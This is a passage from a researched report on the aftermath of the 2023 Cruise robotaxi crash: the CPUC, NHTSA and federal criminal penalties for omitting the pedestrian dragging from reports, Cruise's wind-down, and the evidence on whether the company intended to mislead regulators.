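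On December 1 the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for the omission and for the blog post. The commission said Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days, from October 3 to October 18.

The CPUC's strongest argument was that Cruise had broken its rule against misleading the commission or its staff. A weaker argument relied on a condition that companies send the CPUC every report the DMV requires. The CPUC did not identify a report that Cruise had failed to file. It cited the DMV's finding under a rule about testing, although the car in the crash was providing commercial service under the deployment permit.

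On January 5, 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to give the commission more data about collisions and about cars entering a minimal risk condition. It also asked for mediation, which a judge refused. The CPUC (2024) told Cruise to explain why it should not pay $112,500 ($7,500 for each of the 15 days) or some other amount. The judge also ordered Cruise to file the Quinn Emanuel report with its proposal.

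Cruise raised its offer to the higher figure, and the CPUC accepted the modified settlement on June 20 (CPUC, *Monthly Activity Report*, 2024). The penalty was $112,500, the maximum the commission could impose (Claims Journal, 2024).

The settlement was the maximum under only one of the laws the commission had cited. Another allows up to $100,000 for each offense, with each day counted separately, and on that basis Liedtke (2023) had reported a possible fine of $1.5 million. But that law applies only where no other penalty exists, and California has separate penalties for passenger carriers like Cruise, so the company had a reasonable argument for the lower limit. Because the case settled, the commission did not have to rule on that argument or on whether Cruise had offered the video to the commission's analyst. The settlement was less than a quarter of the $500,000 that Cruise later agreed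 to pay in a federal criminal case, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

San Francisco's transport agency had wanted an independent investigation. SFist (2024) reported that the CPUC declined and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report instead. The agency's request was reasonable, because Cruise had paid for that report and the firm had interviewed no officials. A new inquiry could have compared the officials' recollections with those of Cruise's staff.

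### What companies must report

The case exposed a gap in California's crash reporting. The DMV's collision form for driverless cars includes a written description of the crash, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. It therefore did not file one for October 2 and sent the DMV only a standard accident form with insurance details. On Cruise's reading, companies did not have to describe a crash in writing if the car was in commercial service.

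Under the settlement, Cruise agreed to send reports on its California collisions to the CPUC and NHTSA, but the agreement did not apply to other companies. In November 2024 the CPUC (2024) announced a broader change that lets its staff adjust its reporting requirements for driverless-car companies as the industry develops. The change applies only to the CPUC's requirements, not to what a company must tell the DMV after a crash.

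### What became of Cruise

Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. It planned to keep testing with people behind the wheel, but Mathews reports that it soon took those cars off the road too. On November 2 it filed a recall covering 950 of its driving systems. Cruise said in the filing that after some collisions, including with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, the software might try to pull over when it should stay put. The company had written an update that it said would have kept the car still on October 2, and it promised to install the update before returning any driverless car to service.

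Vogt resigned, and his cofounder Dan Kan followed a day later. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. By January 2024, 11 employees who had some part in the briefings had left. On December 14, 2023, Cruise announced that it was laying off 24 percent of its staff, about 900 people.

Cruise also settled with the pedestrian. Mathews puts the amount between $8 million and $12 million, while SFist puts it at $8 million. The hospital confirmed that it had discharged her but would not say more about her condition.

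By the spring of 2024 General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years, and it was still trying to bring the robotaxis back. That December it announced that it would stop funding them and move Cruise's technical work into driver assistance for privately owned cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. By then Cruise had not run a driverless service in San Francisco for more than a year.

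## What did the federal penalties punish, and did Cruise mean to mislead?

Cruise agreed to two federal penalties, a civil one of $1.5 million and a criminal one of $500,000. Both were for leaving the dragging out of written reports to NHTSA, not for hitting the pedestrian or dragging her.

### Three written reports

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement that imposed the civil penalty, sets out the reporting rules at the time. Under the Standing General Order, a company had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update on the tenth. If it learned something important later, it had to file again by the middle of the following month. The form called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details." The robotaxi began dragging the pedestrian less than two seconds after hitting her, so on any ordinary reading, that description should have included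 the dragging.

At Cruise, a paralegal wrote these reports and also decided whether a crash needed one. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise published, on October 3 he did not know about the dragging. At 11:30 that morning he sent a draft of the 1-Day Report to his supervisor (the managing counsel), the deputy general counsel and the communications director. Both lawyers already knew about the dragging from that morning's NHTSA briefing and the preparation for it.

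Cruise made small changes to the draft. The final version described the pedestrian as passing "completely" through the robotaxi's lane, and the Nissan as "deflecting" her into the robotaxi's path instead of "launching" her. Cruise also removed a line saying the robotaxi was undamaged. Nobody discussed adding that the robotaxi had dragged her, and the paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m.

By then, NHTSA had had the Full Video for 57 minutes, which Cruise's lawyers later used as an excuse. After California suspended the company's permits, an employee asked why the report had left out the pullover, adding that it "must have been an intentional decision." In a reply drafted for a staff meeting and approved by the deputy general counsel, the managing counsel wrote that the report was meant to notify NHTSA of the crash, and that Cruise had already shown the agency "the full video" that morning.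 But he had told a colleague in an October 3 message that the video stopped before the car moved again.

The draft also said that Cruise had uploaded the video after filing the report, when it had done so before. That mistake weakened the company's defense, so it looks more careless than deliberate. Cruise never used the draft reply. At the meeting on October 30, Bleich asked employees to wait for Quinn Emanuel's findings.

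Some employees told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision. The person who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation when the crash happened, disagreed. The firm also disagreed, because the instructions mention "post-crash" details.

The 10-Day Report went wrong for a different reason. The paralegal needed approval only if he changed a report. He asked three colleagues whether there were any updates on the crash, and in particular on the pedestrian's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no," meaning only that the police had not told him how she was. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the company's incident database, and wrote that there were "no updates." NHTSA dates the report to October 11, and Quinn Emanuel's account dates it to October 10. Forbes had already reported the dragging by either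 date.

The paralegal's messages make this misunderstanding believable. But the misunderstanding does not explain the omission in the 1-Day Report, which he had sent to two lawyers who knew what was missing.

On October 12, NHTSA warned Cruise that it would open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a safety-defect investigation, into how the company's cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise's team prepared to call such investigations "punitive" and to stress that it had briefed the agency and sent video within hours. On a call the next day, an NHTSA official pointed out that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging at the briefing and the agency had learned of it only from the uploaded video. NHTSA opened the investigation on October 16, covering the October 2 crash and three other incidents.

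Cruise still took three more weeks to correct its reports, and did so because General Motors pressed it to. After speaking with General Motors, Bleich asked to see the 1-Day Report, which he had not reviewed. He told staff that the next report had to be "complete and accurate." The managing counsel thought the next report could omit the dragging because Cruise was about to describe it in a recall filing. General Motors pressed again, and Cruise wrote in the 30-Day Report of November 3 that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary."

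### The civil penalty

NHTSA officials signed the consent order on September 26, 2024, and the agency announced it four days later. In the order, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the 1-Day and 10-Day Reports but left it out of both. Cruise agreed to pay a penalty, but the order contains neither an admission nor a denial that the company broke the rules. The order does not address whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone.

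Cruise also told NHTSA that it had checked all its earlier crash reports and found four that needed more detail about the crash and what its automated system had done. These were low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The four reports are some evidence that Cruise habitually wrote incomplete reports, rather than departing from its usual practice to hide the dragging. But a habit of saying too little about the car's behavior also suited the company. NHTSA ordered Cruise to produce a plan for more objective reports that describe the automated system's role in each crash.

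Every 90 days, Cruise had to send the agency information about:

- how many cars it operated, and how far they drove, in each zip code
- significant changes to its driving software
- known traffic violations, including ones that had not led to a ticket
- the safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its service

NHTSA and Cruise also had to meet every quarter, with General Motors representatives present. The order's basic term was two years, ending in the fall of 2026, and NHTSA could extend it by up to a year. ABC News' *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* quotes a statement in which Cruise called the agreement "a step forward in a new chapter." Less than three months later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, so Cruise had much less to report.

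Since June 2025, NHTSA has given companies five days instead of one to file the first report on a serious crash. More time would probably not have helped Cruise, because its director of systems integrity had told colleagues about the dragging almost 11 hours before the company filed.

### The criminal charge

Liedtke (2024) reported on the Justice Department's investigation on January 26, 2024, in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation into the gruesome Cruise robotaxi*. That November, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record and simultaneously suspended the case under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets set conditions.

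Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025) identifies the law as Section 1519 of Title 18 of the United States Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly falsify a record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation or an agency's handling of other official business. The investigation does not have to be open yet, which matters here because Cruise filed both faulty reports before NHTSA opened one.

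According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. The agreed facts support the company's account of the NHTSA briefing, including the failed attempt to show the dragging on video. The offense was submitting a 1-Day Report that left out the dragging and failing to correct it in the 10-Day Report. The agreed facts also include the upload of the Full Video on the same day, so prosecutors knew about Cruise's best defense when they brought the charge.

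The agreement lasts three years, until November 2027. Cruise had to pay the $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year. If Cruise breaks the agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge. The case was against the company alone, and the announcement mentioned no charges against individuals.

Prosecutors gave several reasons for settling. Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and published the results, made witnesses available, and shared some documents that it could have withheld as confidential legal communications. The employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. But Cruise had offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating.

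Courthouse News described the punishment as relatively light. The $500,000 fine equaled the usual federal maximum for a company convicted of one felony, which can be higher if the crime caused a large gain or loss. But prosecutors were lenient in suspending the prosecution. Gibson Dunn counted 75 corporate guilty pleas in 2024, but only 22 agreements that deferred or avoided prosecution.

### The evidence on intent

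Quinn Emanuel had reached a more favorable conclusion in January 2024, finding that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. It instead blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. This finding did not rule out intent, and the firm said it was still reviewing documents. But it also made the stronger claim that employees had tried to show the Full Video "in good faith."

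Its main argument is that Cruise would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. Cruise also played the video for city officials that afternoon, which made it more likely that the agencies would compare what they had learned. The managing counsel's message of October 3 supports this argument, because a person planning to keep the dragging secret would not have written, as he did, that Cruise would send NHTSA the complete video and that he expected questions.

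The argument is weaker if Cruise had a more limited aim, such as keeping officials' attention on the Nissan for as long as possible. NHTSA had asked for a video before the briefing, so Cruise would have had trouble refusing. Cruise uploaded the file only after both the NHTSA and DMV briefings, and the DMV waited another ten days for its copy. The argument also depends on treating Cruise as a single decision-maker, but different employees dealt with different agencies.

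The answers that staff prepared for NHTSA are evidence for both sides. The team was ready to explain the pullover, and people planning to deny something do not usually prepare to explain it. But the team also knew that the pullover mattered and intended to discuss it only if someone asked, and once the video failed, officials no longer had a reason to ask.

Quinn Emanuel says employees stayed silent afterward because they were too attached to the idea that "the video speaks for itself." That may explain a half-hour call with a bad connection, but it explains the rest of the day less well. Less than two and a half hours after the deputy general counsel wrote that no regulator had noticed the dragging, Cruise filed a report that did not mention it.

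Secondhand evidence also suggests that some employees were glad the DMV had missed the dragging. One interviewee, who had not attended the DMV meeting, said someone who had was relieved and felt "kind of lucky they didn't ask." Another had heard that an attendee said something like "phew, DMV didn't notice." A third employee texted that he had heard an attendee call the company lucky, but later said he had not heard the remark himself.

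Quinn Emanuel answers that relief "does not establish intent to deceive in the first instance." This is correct because people can be relieved about something they did not plan, but it does not settle whether anyone decided to stay silent after realizing the officials had missed the dragging.

Later messages suggest that Cruise's leaders did not know either. On October 23, almost three weeks after the NHTSA call, the deputy general counsel wrote that Bleich needed to hear about a remark made on it, that nobody would want the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. After the suspension, Vogt complained to Bleich that the government affairs team had not volunteered the car's second movement, and wrote that someone must have made "a bad judgement call." Bleich replied that he did not know of a deliberate decision by the briefing team. Vogt was poorly placed to complain, since he had known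 about the dragging from early on October 3 and had attended an internal debriefing on the DMV meeting that day.

### How far do the finding and the admission conflict?

Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV suspended the permits. The firm interviewed no regulators. In his Stanford commentary, *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith points out that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The firm also does not say who at General Motors pressed Cruise to correct the 30-Day Report. Smith accuses Cruise of intentionally misleading the public but does not make the same accusation about regulators.

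These limits are a reason to be cautious about the firm's conclusion on intent, but less so about the evidence it collected, since most of what is known against Cruise comes from the firm's report.

| | Quinn Emanuel report | NHTSA consent order | Deferred prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | September 2024 | November 2024 |
| Main subject | Cruise's dealings with officials, especially the briefings | The 1-Day and 10-Day Reports | The 1-Day Report |
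| Basis | A law firm's review for Cruise and General Motors | A settlement between NHTSA and Cruise | A settlement between prosecutors and Cruise |
| Intent | Not established | Not addressed | Admitted, as part of the charge |

Quinn Emanuel found that nobody had been shown to mislead regulators, and ten months later Cruise admitted to a crime that requires intent. The finding and the admission are compatible on the NHTSA briefing, because the prosecutors also accepted that Cruise had tried to show the dragging. They conflict over the 1-Day Report. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission in that report to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and supervised the paralegal poorly, and its finding makes no exception for written reports.

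The admission is strong evidence, because Cruise had access to its own staff and records, and it had good reason to resist the charge. Prosecutors also had more time than Quinn Emanuel. But companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid the risk of a trial, and no court tested the evidence here. The charge is also broader than an accusation of lying. An intent to "influence" NHTSA might include wanting the agency to begin with an account that emphasized the Nissan, even if Cruise expected officials to find the dragging in the video.

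A company can intend something only through the people who act for it. The paralegal who filed the 1-Day Report said he did not know about the dragging. If he was telling the truth, the intent Cruise admitted to must have been someone else's, and prosecutors did not identify that person in their announcement.
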